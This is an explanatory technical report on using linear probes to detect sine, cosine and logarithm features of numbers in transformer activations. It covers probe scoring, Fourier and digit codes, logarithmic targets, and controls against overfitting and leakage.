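# Linear probes for sine, cosine and logarithm features in transformer activations

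## What a linear probe can show about a function of a quantity

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations, without changing the network, to test whether a weighted sum of those activations recovers some value. The value is often a label, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, but it can also be a function of a quantity, such as the logarithm of a number in the prompt or the cosine of an angle that the model must infer from data. Researchers now commonly use probes for sines, cosines and logarithms to study how transformers handle numbers. A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the function, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

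### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. It assigns each token a vector of d numbers, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In large language models, d is in the thousands. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

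Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) applies the same nonlinear transformation at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving normalisation aside, as Barez, Wu and colleagues do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the activation after the third layer is

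h₃ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + (Attn₃ + MLP₃)

where h₀ is the embedding. This running sum is the residual stream, and researchers usually fit their probes to it.

### The probe and its score

Suppose that each prompt in a set contains a number n. The researcher picks a target, meaning the function of n that the probe has to predict, runs the model on every prompt, and records the activation h at the number's token in one chosen layer. The probe is then

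ŷ = w·h + b

with one weight in w for each of the d entries of h, and an offset b. Least squares picks the w and b that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − ŷ)². With thousands of weights and only a few hundred numbers this can go badly wrong, since the fit can match every training example exactly and still predict nothing new. Ridge regression is a common remedy. It minimises Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the constant λ sets how heavily large weights count against a solution. If the target is a category, such as the last digit of n, a linear classifier takes the place of the regression: it computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities.

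The standard score for a regression is R², the share of the target's variance that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

with ȳ the mean of the target. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the mean scores 0. On new data the score can fall below 0. It means most when the researcher computes it on held-out values, numbers that appear nowhere in the probe's training prompts.

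Linear probing in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio used it to monitor image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image network, the error of their probes in naming the object fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. No layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so the error falls because the information takes a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in them.

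Linear form matters especially in a transformer because several of its parts act on the residual stream through matrix multiplication. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that any feature the model reads out through such a linear map must occupy the same set of directions in every context. To create a case without that constraint, they trained a transformer to divide modulo 97 and gave it a nonlinear output stage. The output stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe missed information that was present in the activations, so a low probe score is poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

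### Why the form of the function matters

Researchers can fit three probes to the same activations with n, log n and cos(2πn/10) as targets, and the three scores will mean different things. To see why, suppose the activation holds n along a single direction and nothing else about the number, so that h = n·u + c for a fixed direction u and a fixed vector c. Every probe then outputs

w·h + b = (w·u)n + (w·c + b)

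which is a straight line in n whatever weights the fit selects. Over the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the best straight line explains all of the variance of n, about 80% of the variance of log n, and less than 0.1% of the variance of cos(2πn/10), a curve that rises and falls ten times over that range. So a high R² for this cosine on held-out values is evidence that an earlier stage of the model, the embedding or one of the layers, has already done the nonlinear work. The argument does need a short period. A wave that completes only a small part of its cycle between 1 and 100 is close to a straight line there, and a plain encoding of n would be enough for a high score.

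A linear probe gives much weaker evidence for a logarithm feature than for a sine or cosine. A model with no logarithm feature could still produce an R² of 0.8 for log n, so that score means little without the score for n itself for comparison.

A study of the board game Othello shows the same sensitivity to form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes the study, which used a small GPT model trained on game records. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, so the two differ only in form. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation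 is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

### The value of a sine and the word "sin"

"The model encodes sine" can mean that its activations represent the symbol "sin" or that they represent the function's value. When a model reads "sin(0.5)", its activations will almost certainly encode the presence of the symbol. A linear classifier could probably separate such prompts from prompts with "cos" or "log" almost perfectly, but this would not show whether the activations encode 0.479, the value of sin(0.5). Symbolic features are common. Lee and colleagues list one in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet for code that implements addition, which marks the topic without giving the sum of any two numbers. The symbol itself does not have to occur. Saurez and colleagues found that in the language model Llama 3 8B, the activation for a country's name usually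 aligned better with indirect mentions of that country than with mentions of others. A direction for "sine" might likewise respond to any passage about trigonometry.

A probe for the value of a function needs a target that varies while the wording stays the same. The inputs 0.5 and 2.64 are far apart, but both have a sine of about 0.48, while the sine of 3.64 is about −0.48. A direction that encodes the sine must give similar readings for the first two inputs and an opposite reading for the third. A model could also encode the sine of an angle without "sin" anywhere in its input, for example when it predicts the swing of a pendulum from a list of positions.

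### Decoding, organisation and use

Discussions of such results often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a probe can decode the function from the activations, that the function organises the activations, and that the model computes with it. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) looked for evidence for all three on a deliberately simple task. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and d between 2 and 32, on sequences of pairs (x, y) in which y = wx. The slope w varies between sequences and never appears in the input, so a model that works by multiplying x by w must infer w.

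A probe is enough to show that a quantity can be decoded from a model's activations. Probes generally recovered w from the larger models, often linearly, but often could not recover it from the smaller ones. A model can do the task without w, even though w can look indispensable to a human. Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, it can compute the ratio x₂/x₁ and multiply y₁ by it.

Organisation concerns how much of the activation the function accounts for, which an ordinary probe does not measure. Imagine activations with a total variance of 100 units, of which 1 unit lies along a direction that tracks log n exactly and the other 99 have nothing to do with n. A probe for log n scores a perfect 1. A reverse probe turns the regression round and predicts the activation from the function, and in this example it would explain 1% of the variance. For a period of ten, the reverse probe has the form

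h ≈ a·cos(2πn/10) + b·sin(2πn/10) + c

where a, b and c are now vectors. Distances between activations offer another check. If a logarithm organises them, the activation for 10 should lie about as far from the one for 100 as from the one for 1; if a period of ten does, 13 and 23 should lie close together.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that w and w² often explained a large part of the variance in some activations. They count this as weak causal evidence, arguing that there is no clear reason for a model to devote part of its state to a value it does not use. That conclusion seems too strong, because a reverse probe still shows only correlation, and training does not guarantee that a model stores only what it needs.

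To show that the model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activation and measure how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation, or one component of it, during a run, usually with the activation from a different prompt. If a patch from a prompt with n = 7 into a prompt with n = 3 shifts the answer towards the one for 7, the patched part carries information that later layers use. Ablation removes information. The researcher sets an activation to zero or to its average, or subtracts only its component along the probe's direction, which leaves h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. A drop in performance suggests that the model relied on the missing part, but Barez and colleagues caution that an unchanged output proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

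Kantamneni and colleagues used their reverse probes to overwrite activations so that every model should behave as if w were 0.5. This worked in 4 of the 25 models, partially worked in 5 and failed in 16. When a model encoded w² but not w, its outputs showed slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since both numbers have the same square. The success rate is low for such a simple task, although some failures may be due to the edit rather than the hypothesis.

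Kantamneni and colleagues' second task, predicting the motion of an oscillating mass, shows how a probe can succeed on a function the model does not use. Linear probes recovered the key quantities of three different numerical methods, with best R² values of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84. The researchers suspect that the model used only the method with the highest score. When they generated artificial activations from that method's quantity alone, probes for the other two quantities scored close to what they had on the real activations. Functions of the same variable often correlate, and when they do, a probe for one will also pick up another.

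A probe's accuracy can be high where activations have no causal effect on the model's output and low where they do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but those tokens had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, these tokens did influence the answer, but the probe could read the count from them only weakly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for features with large weights in a single probe. When the researchers perturbed these features, some changed only the probe's output, while others also changed the model's behaviour. These findings are consistent with the advice of Barez and colleagues to treat probes as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions.

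### Why logarithms and sines

The logarithm came from psychology. Humans and various animals can judge roughly how many items they see without counting, an ability known as the number sense. These judgements follow Weber's law, which *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* gives as ΔI/I = c, meaning that the smallest difference an observer can detect is a constant fraction of the quantity. Someone who can just tell 12 dots from 10 will need about 120 dots to tell them from 100. A logarithmic scale turns equal ratios into equal distances, since log 12 − log 10 = log 120 − log 100. This makes it appealing to think of a logarithmically compressed mental number line, which *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* calls a metaphor. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* cites some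 neural support for it, from recordings in monkeys in which the responses of parietal neurons to numerosity follow its logarithm.

The hypothesis that language models encode log n comes from research on how people represent quantities, where logarithmic encoding is still disputed. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, a model with logarithmic encoding fitted people's estimates of quantities far better than a linear one, but the comparison was inconclusive when people had to discriminate between quantities. In *More linear than log?*, children aged three to five placed quantities on a line, and a linear model described their placements better overall.

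The idea of probing for sines and cosines came from finding them inside neural networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113 maps its inputs to sines and cosines of a few frequencies, and that removing those frequencies reduces its performance to chance. Sines and cosines place numbers on a circle, which suits this task because counting past 112 leads back to 0. In decimal notation the units digit repeats every ten, so cos(2πn/10) is an obvious feature to look for in a language model that does ordinary arithmetic.

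## Writing sines, cosines and logarithms as probe targets

A probe for cos(2πn/10) alone can miss a period-10 feature completely. Nothing in training favors a wave that peaks at n = 0, as this cosine does, so the target must allow for any phase. Sines, cosines and logarithms also overlap with one another and with n itself, and a researcher can calculate the overlap before running any model. Calculations below without a cited source were worked out from the definitions for this report.

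### Why the sine and cosine belong together

Let ω = 2π/T, the angle by which a wave of period T advances from one whole number to the next. For any two weights A and B,

A cos(ωn) + B sin(ωn) = R cos(ωn − δ)

with R = √(A² + B²), cos δ = A/R and sin δ = B/R. A weighted sum of the two is therefore always one wave of period T. Its height is R, and its phase δ sets where the peak falls. Changing A and B gives every height and every phase, so a pair of probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, covers all waves of that period.

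A single probe does not. Suppose the activations hold the wave cos(ωn + φ) and nothing else about n. Written out, that wave is

cos φ · cos(ωn) − sin φ · sin(ωn)

Over a whole number of periods, cos(ωn) and sin(ωn) are uncorrelated and have the same variance. A probe for sin(ωn) therefore reaches R² = sin²φ, and a probe for cos(ωn) reaches cos²φ. The sine probe scores 0 when φ is 0, and both probes score 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. The wave is equally strong in both cases, but only the sum of the two scores, which is always 1, shows this.

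The sum rises to 2 if the activations contain two waves of the same period with different phases, because a probe can build any wave of that period from them. The numbers then lie on a circle, or on an ellipse if one wave is stronger. With only a single wave, they lie along a line and some of them coincide. For cos(2πn/10), numbers ending in 3 fall on the same point as numbers ending in 7. A sum of 1 can come from a single wave or from a noisy circle that gives two scores of 0.5. Probing for cos(ωn − δ) at several values of δ distinguishes the two, because the score for a single wave varies between 0 and 1 as δ changes, while the score for an evenly noisy circle stays the same.

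*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies separate sine and cosine probes to a Llama model, for every whole period from 1 to 150. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fit the pair as one "circular probe". For a digit t in base b, the target is the point

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

and the probe is a matrix with two rows that minimises the squared distance to that point. This distance is the sum of the two squared errors, so the fit is the same as two separate regressions. A further step converts the two outputs into an angle and the angle into a digit. That step is nonlinear, but it has no weights to fit.

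The number of points on the circle determines how accurate the angle must be. Ten digits are 36 degrees apart, so rounding gives the right one if the error stays below 18 degrees. Levy and Geva also placed the numbers up to 2,000 on a single circle, which leaves a margin of 0.09 degrees. They recovered fewer than 1% of the numbers exactly, against about 91% in Llama 3 8B when they read the number digit by digit in base 10. The low figure shows that any such wave is too imprecise to identify a number, but the wave could still be present. An R² for the sine and cosine pair would be a better test of that.

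Both approaches need a list of periods in advance. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, let the probe learn them. It computes several weighted sums z₁, z₂, … of the activation and gives every candidate number r from 0 to 999 the score

Σ zⱼ aⱼ sin(φⱼ + fⱼ r)

where training sets the amplitude aⱼ, phase φⱼ and frequency fⱼ of each wave. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction. This can pick up a period that nobody thought to list. The drawback is that a search over frequencies has no single exact solution, whereas with a fixed period least squares gives the best A and B directly, and the phase comes with them.

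### Periods that coincide on whole numbers

A wave of period 10/9 completes nine cycles while a wave of period 10 completes one. On whole numbers they are nevertheless the same wave:

cos(2πn · 9/10) = cos(2πn − 2πn/10) = cos(2πn/10)

because 2πn is a whole number of turns. The sine changes sign but keeps its size, and a probe can absorb the sign in its weights. The effect, known as aliasing, makes every period shorter than 2 equivalent to a period of at least 2 or to a constant. A list of targets can therefore start at T = 2. At T = 1, the first period that *Arithmetic in the Wild* lists, the cosine is always 1 and the sine always 0, so there is no variance for R² to measure.

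*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) models the activation for a number from 0 to 99 as a combination of nine functions: the number itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. At T = 2, the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, which separates even numbers from odd ones, and the sine is 0 for every whole number. The zero sine doesn't affect an ordinary regression, but software usually returns values near 10⁻¹⁶ instead of exact zeros, and a script that rescales every function to the same variance would turn this rounding error into a target with as much variance as the others.

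### A circle or a digit code

A probe for cos(2πn/10) can succeed on a model that has no circle, even though its success seems to suggest one. Suppose the model has ten separate directions, one for each last digit, and the activation for n points along the direction for n's last digit. Since cos(2πn/10) depends only on that digit, a probe can give the direction for digit r the weight cos(2πr/10) and recover the target exactly.

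The same method recovers any function of the last digit, including every wave that completes a whole number of cycles in ten steps. These waves are the harmonics of period 10. Their distinct periods are 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, because higher harmonics alias to these. The first four periods each contribute a cosine and a sine, and the last contributes only a cosine, which makes nine functions. Ten points in general position also span nine dimensions around their mean, so the harmonics account for everything that a digit code contains.

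*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports unusually strong components with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the outputs of attention and MLP layers. These are four of the five harmonics of a period of 10, and they would fit either a set of circles or a digit code.

Two measurements can separate the alternatives, and the first is the power at each harmonic. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that makes this power easy to interpret. Averaging the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 within each residue class modulo 10 gives ten class means. The Fourier transform of these means equals the transform of all 1,000 embeddings at the harmonics, up to a constant factor, because each harmonic has the same value at every number in a class. The paper also shows that the total power at the harmonics, divided by the number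 of embeddings, is the variance between the class means.

A pure circle of period 10 has all of this power at period 10. For ten perpendicular directions of equal length, 2/9 of the power is at each of the periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 2.5, and 1/9 is at period 2.

The other measurement is the distance between class means. If the code gives each digit its own direction, with all directions perpendicular and equal in length, every pair of digits is the same distance apart. If the digits are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the means for 3 and 4 are about 0.62 apart and those for 3 and 8 are 2 apart.

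Most real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If a model held every harmonic in its own set of dimensions, with power in the proportions above, its ten class means would be equally far apart, and it would have a digit code. "Fourier features" and "digit directions" would then describe the same arrangement. The power at all five harmonics can show where a model falls between the extremes, which a single R² for period 10 cannot.

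A failed cosine probe can also be misread, because the activations may still encode the digit in another form. If they hold a period-2 feature and a period-5 feature but nothing at period 10, probes for the period-10 sine and cosine would score 0, since different harmonics are uncorrelated. A linear classifier with one weight vector per digit would still get every digit right, because the two features together identify the last digit. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) includes both kinds of probe, which would expose such a case. If both succeed, the activations could still hold either a circle or a digit code.

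The tens digit raises the same problem at a larger scale. In Levy and Geva's circular target for it, the angle stays fixed for ten numbers and then jumps by 36 degrees. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's wave of period 100, the angle advances by 3.6 degrees at every step. A sine and cosine of period 100 still explain about 97% of the variance of the stepped target, so probes will rarely distinguish the two by R² alone. The difference is clearest at the boundaries between tens. Under the stepped target, 38 and 39 have the same angle and 39 and 40 are 36 degrees apart, while under the smooth target both pairs are 3.6 degrees apart.

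### When a sine is close to a straight line

A sine is close to a straight line over a small part of its cycle, so a linear probe for a sine is informative only if the inputs spread over more than that. Before probing small transformers for sin(10x), Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, checked whether a linear function of x could predict the target for their inputs, which came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

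For such an x, the covariance of x and sin(bx) is b·exp(−b²/2), and the variance of sin(bx) is (1 − exp(−2b²))/2. Since x has variance 1, the correlation is

corr(x, sin bx) = b·exp(−b²/2) / √((1 − exp(−2b²))/2)

The square of this correlation is the R² that a sine probe would reach if the activations held nothing but x.

| b | corr(x, sin bx) | R² from x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
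| 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 3·10⁻²¹ | effectively 0 |

At b = 1, a probe could score 0.85 on a model that had not computed a sine. At b = 10, the wave completes a cycle every 0.63 units, and a straight line is useless as a predictor. Wu and colleagues' printed formula lacks the square root and would give an impossible correlation of 1.40 at b = 1. Their conclusion that the correlation is below 10⁻²⁰ at b = 10 is still correct.

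How close sin(bx) is to a straight line depends on b multiplied by the standard deviation of x. If x had a standard deviation of 0.1, sin(10x) would be as close to a straight line as sin(x) is in the first row of the table.

The cosine needs to be checked against x² as well as x. Its correlation with x is 0 for every b, because cos(bx) is the same for x and −x, so a comparison with x alone would never reveal an overlap with a simpler feature. Its correlation with x² is −b²·exp(−b²/2) / (1 − exp(−b²)), which is −0.96 at b = 1. A model that had only squared its input would therefore give a cosine probe an R² of 0.92. At b = 10 this correlation is also practically 0.

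For numbers spread evenly over k complete cycles of a sine, the number n itself explains 6/(π²k²) of the sine's variance. That is 0.6% for ten cycles and 61% for one. A sine of period 100 completes one cycle on the numbers 0 to 99, and these are the longest period and the range that Kantamneni and Tegmark use. They write that they are cautious about low frequencies, and that they chose this one because it is strong in the spectrum and people count in base 10. Their model also includes n, and the overlap makes it hard to tell how much of the fit comes from the sine and how much from n. The cosine of period 100 barely overlaps with n on this range, so it is the better of the two to examine.

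### Choosing a logarithmic target

The base of the logarithm has no effect on R². Since log₂ n = ln n / ln 2, changing the base multiplies the target by a constant, and the fitted weights and offset scale by the same constant, including in ridge regression. The mean squared error is about 11 times as large for log₂ n as for log₁₀ n, so it is comparable only between studies that use the same base.

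Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so they need a convention. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) includes zero by predicting n as exp(w·h + b) − 1, so the linear part must match log(n + 1). The added 1 hardly matters for large n, but for values well below 1, log(n + 1) is almost the same as n, so the target is no longer logarithmic. Converting lengths from metres to kilometres also changes the shape of log(n + 1), whereas it only shifts log n by a constant, which the offset b absorbs. For negative numbers, one option is to probe separately for the sign and the logarithm of the absolute value.

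In the title of a paper by Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, "linearly" refers to the probe. It does not mean that activations follow n rather than log n. All the paper's probes predict log₂ n, which the researchers chose for numerical stability because their numbers have between 2 and 10 digits. The study therefore does not compare n and log n as targets, although Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, cites it as evidence for a linear scale.

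How closely n and log n overlap depends on how the numbers are distributed. Take x spread uniformly from 0 to N. The value of N doesn't matter, since rescaling x only shifts its logarithm, so let N = 1. Then x has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, ln x has mean −1 and variance 1, and x·ln x has mean −1/4. The covariance is −1/4 + 1/2 = 1/4, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

corr(x, log x) = (1/4) / √(1/12) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87

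The same calculation for other distributions gives the following values. In a log-uniform distribution, each tenfold range is equally likely, so as many values lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

| Distribution of x | corr(x, log x) | R² for log x from x alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to N | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Uniform over one doubling, such as 50 to 100 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| Log-uniform over one factor of ten | 0.96 | 0.92 |
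| Log-uniform over three factors of ten | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Log-uniform over nine factors of ten | 0.51 | 0.26 |

If the inputs span only a single doubling, an experiment would need extremely precise activations to distinguish a logarithmic encoding from a linear one. Evidence for a logarithmic encoding should therefore come from inputs that span several factors of ten and include enough small values.

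### Alternatives to the logarithm

A wide range of n is enough to separate log n from n, but other functions also flatten out as n grows. When n is sampled log-uniformly over three orders of magnitude, log n has a correlation of 0.96 with the cube root of n and 0.996 with n to the power 0.1. A good score for log n is therefore evidence of compression, meaning that the gaps between successive numbers shrink as the numbers grow, but it is weak evidence that the curve is exactly logarithmic.

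Power laws provide a systematic comparison, since n^β is the plain number at β = 1 and approaches the shape of log n as β goes to 0. Cacioli fits three formulas to the distance d between the activations of two numbers:

- d = a + b·|n₁ − n₂|
- d = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|
- d = a + b·|n₁^β − n₂^β|

Cacioli uses 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and obtains a β of about 0.01, which on this range is almost indistinguishable from a logarithm. His three formulas all predict the same distances, so their fits can be compared directly. Three separate probes lack this advantage. The R² scores of probes for n and log n are shares of different variances, so a higher score for one need not mean that it describes the activations better. A reverse probe would also allow a direct comparison. Cacioli concedes that any smooth compression would lead to similar results in his analysis of distances, and claims only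 that the distances are compressed in a roughly logarithmic way.

Ordinary probes can also miss uneven spacing between numbers. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using the numbers' values, with partial least squares, which finds directions that vary together with the target. Both methods put the numbers in order, but only principal component analysis showed the gaps between them shrinking systematically. A method that fits to n will favour directions in which n is evenly spaced, even if those directions account for little of the activation.

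Digit count is the easiest alternative to overlook. A model could encode only that 7,412 has four digits, perhaps because its tokenizer splits the number into four tokens. The digit count equals log₁₀ n rounded down, plus one. If the values of n are log-uniform, digit count explains 89% of the variance of log n over three orders of magnitude and 99% over nine. Widening the range therefore makes digit count harder to rule out, even though it helps to rule out n itself.

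The data of Zhu and colleagues cover nine digit lengths with 1,000 entries each, so a probe that used only digit count could reach an R² of 0.99 while typically being wrong by a factor of about 1.8. They found that predictions from the earliest layer they plotted clustered by length, but those from a middle layer followed the actual values closely. Scoring the probe separately within each length would remove the effect of digit count. Even within a single length, though, n itself explains 92% of the variance in log n if the values are log-uniform, so a convincing case for a logarithm needs both the wide range and the test within lengths.

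### Absolute and relative error

Least squares on n penalises absolute error, so a miss of 10 adds the same amount to the loss whether the number is 20 or 2,000. On ln n, the loss depends on the ratio of the prediction to the true value, because ln n̂ − ln n = ln(n̂/n). For small errors, this difference is close to the relative error. With this target, overshooting by 10 adds about 6,600 times as much to the loss at 20 as at 2,000.

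This explains why Zhu and colleagues avoided n as a target. If the values are uniform within each length, a probe for n with an R² of 0.999 on their data would have a typical error of about 60 million. That is larger than any number with seven digits or fewer, and such numbers make up two thirds of the data. The score would still be almost perfect because the ten-digit numbers account for nearly all of the variance.

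A high R² for log n can also hide large errors. Zhu and colleagues found that, at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions fell within 1% of the true number despite the high R². On data with this spread, a typical error of 1% would require an R² of about 0.999997. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports the median relative error of its log₂ probes, which is easier to interpret. The error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19.06% on scientific papers, where R² was only 0.51. These last two figures are compatible because a few very large errors can greatly lower R² while barely affecting the median.

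The choice of score can favour one target over another. Kadlčík and colleagues round each prediction to the nearest whole number and count exact matches on the numbers 0 to 999, so every correct prediction needs an absolute error below 0.5. A logarithmic probe with a constant relative error of 1% would fail at every number above 50 and get only about 5% of them right. The 1% criterion of Zhu and colleagues has the opposite bias, because it allows an error of 0.1 at 10 and of 10 million at a billion. A study that compares n with log n should convert both sets of predictions to the same units and report both absolute and relative error.

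## Fitting the probe and ruling out false positives

A linear probe can easily score high even when the activations contain nothing of interest, mainly because activations usually have more dimensions than the experiment has distinct numbers. Least squares can then fit any target exactly.

Cacioli fitted a ridge probe for log n to the activations for his 26 numbers, each with 4,096 entries. The probe reached R² = 1.0 at every layer, so he couldn't use its score to choose a layer. He attributes the perfect fit to the number of dimensions. To check the probe's direction, he instead required the first principal component of the 26 activations to have a correlation above 0.80 with log n.

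### More dimensions than numbers

With its d weights and offset, a probe has d + 1 unknowns. Each of m numbers contributes one equation:

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

If m is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position, these equations have a solution for any targets y. Cacioli had 26 equations and 4,097 unknowns, so his probe would have fitted 26 random values just as well as the logarithms.

The problem shrinks slowly as m grows. If the target is pure noise and m exceeds d + 1, the average R² of a least-squares fit on its own training data is d/(m − 1). With 4,096 weights (d) and 10,000 numbers (m), this average is still 0.41.

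More prompts don't help if they reuse the same numbers. Suppose a researcher puts each of the 26 numbers into 1,000 sentences. This gives 26,000 activations, far more than the number of unknowns, but the target still takes only 26 values. If each activation is roughly a fixed vector for the number plus a contribution from the sentence, the probe's weights can ignore the sentence and map each of the 26 vectors to its target value. The probe will also score well on new sentences that contain the same numbers.

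The test set must consist of numbers that do not appear in any training prompt. If 47 is a test number, every prompt that contains 47 belongs to the test set. Kadlčík and colleagues had to split their data by number because they probed input embeddings, and a model has only one embedding for the token "42". They divided the integers from 0 to 999 into 20 groups and tested the probe on each group after training it on the others. Their sinusoidal probe chose only among the training numbers during training, but among all 1,000 numbers during testing.

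### From activations to a score

Before fitting the probe, the researcher must choose which token's activation to record. The last token of the number is the safer choice, because most language models process text from left to right, so the activation at the first piece of a split number cannot contain the later digits. Whether a number is split depends on the tokenizer. Llama 3 had a single token for 25 of Cacioli's 26 numbers, while Mistral split all of them.

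Researchers often probe every layer and report the best score. The highest of 33 noisy scores, one per layer, is biased upwards, so the final score must come from numbers that weren't used to choose the layer. This requires three groups of numbers: a training group for fitting the probe's weights, a validation group for choosing the layer and the ridge penalty λ, and a test group for computing the final score once, at the end. If there are too few numbers for three groups, cross-validation can rotate the test group, with the layer and penalty chosen again inside each training portion. Any rescaling or principal component analysis must also be fitted on the training numbers alone.

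R² is unstable when a test group contains only a few numbers, because their variance may happen to be small. It is better to collect the held-out predictions from all rotations and compute one R² from them.

### Scattered numbers, whole ranges and missing digits

A split by value can still be too easy. If the test numbers are scattered, 47 may be missing from the training data while 46 and 48 are present. When activations change smoothly with n, the probe's output for 47 will tend to fall between its outputs for the two neighbours. As a rough guide, suppose that it falls exactly halfway. For a wave of period T, with ω = 2π/T, the halfway point is

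[cos(ω(n − 1)) + cos(ω(n + 1))] / 2 = cos ω · cos(ωn)

The prediction is the correct value multiplied by cos ω, which gives R² = 1 − (1 − cos ω)².

| Period T | R² from interpolation alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | above 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 |

A probe could score 0.96 for a period of ten on activations that are smooth but have no periodic feature. Interpolation does not raise scores for periods of 4 or below, so good scores for those periods are more convincing.

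In Llama 3 1B, the probe of Kadlčík and colleagues misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. All four are near an end of the range, where a missing number has few or no neighbours on one side. A probe that relied partly on interpolation would be expected to make errors there, but four errors are too few to establish that this one did, and 0 and 4 may be unusual tokens for other reasons.

Holding out a whole range removes the test numbers' neighbours from the training set. For example, a probe trained on 0 to 79 and tested on 80 to 99 has to continue the wave with the correct phase. This test also clearly separates n from log n. If the activations contain only n, a natural-logarithm probe trained on 1 to 100 outputs about 31 at n = 1,000 instead of the correct 6.9.

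A probe's success on a range of numbers it wasn't trained on is strong evidence for the feature, but failure is harder to interpret. For instance, a model may represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, and a probe trained only on two-digit numbers cannot learn the difference.

Holding out every number that ends in 7 can distinguish a circle of period 10 from a digit code, in which each last digit has its own direction. Neither split can do this. On a circle, the other nine digits determine the plane, and the probe places 7 correctly at (−0.31, −0.95). In a digit code with ten perpendicular directions of equal length, the probe learns nothing about the direction for 7 from the other digits, so it outputs its offset, about (0.03, 0.11).

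### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, an early language model built on recurrent networks, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, used wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

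Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe was barely more accurate on real tags but much better at learning meaningless ones. The linear probe's 71.2% shows that linear probes can learn meaningless tags too.

The equivalent control for a number probe is to shuffle the target's values among the numbers and keep each number's assigned value fixed across prompts. With 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions, the control score would be 1.0 and the selectivity 0.

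Splitting the data by value, so that no number occurs in both training and test, guards against most of the memorization that the control task is meant to detect. Hewitt and Liang point out that control accuracy cannot exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest, so with this split it should be at chance. The control is still worth running because a score clearly above chance would indicate a leak, such as "1000" in the training group and "1,000" in the test group.

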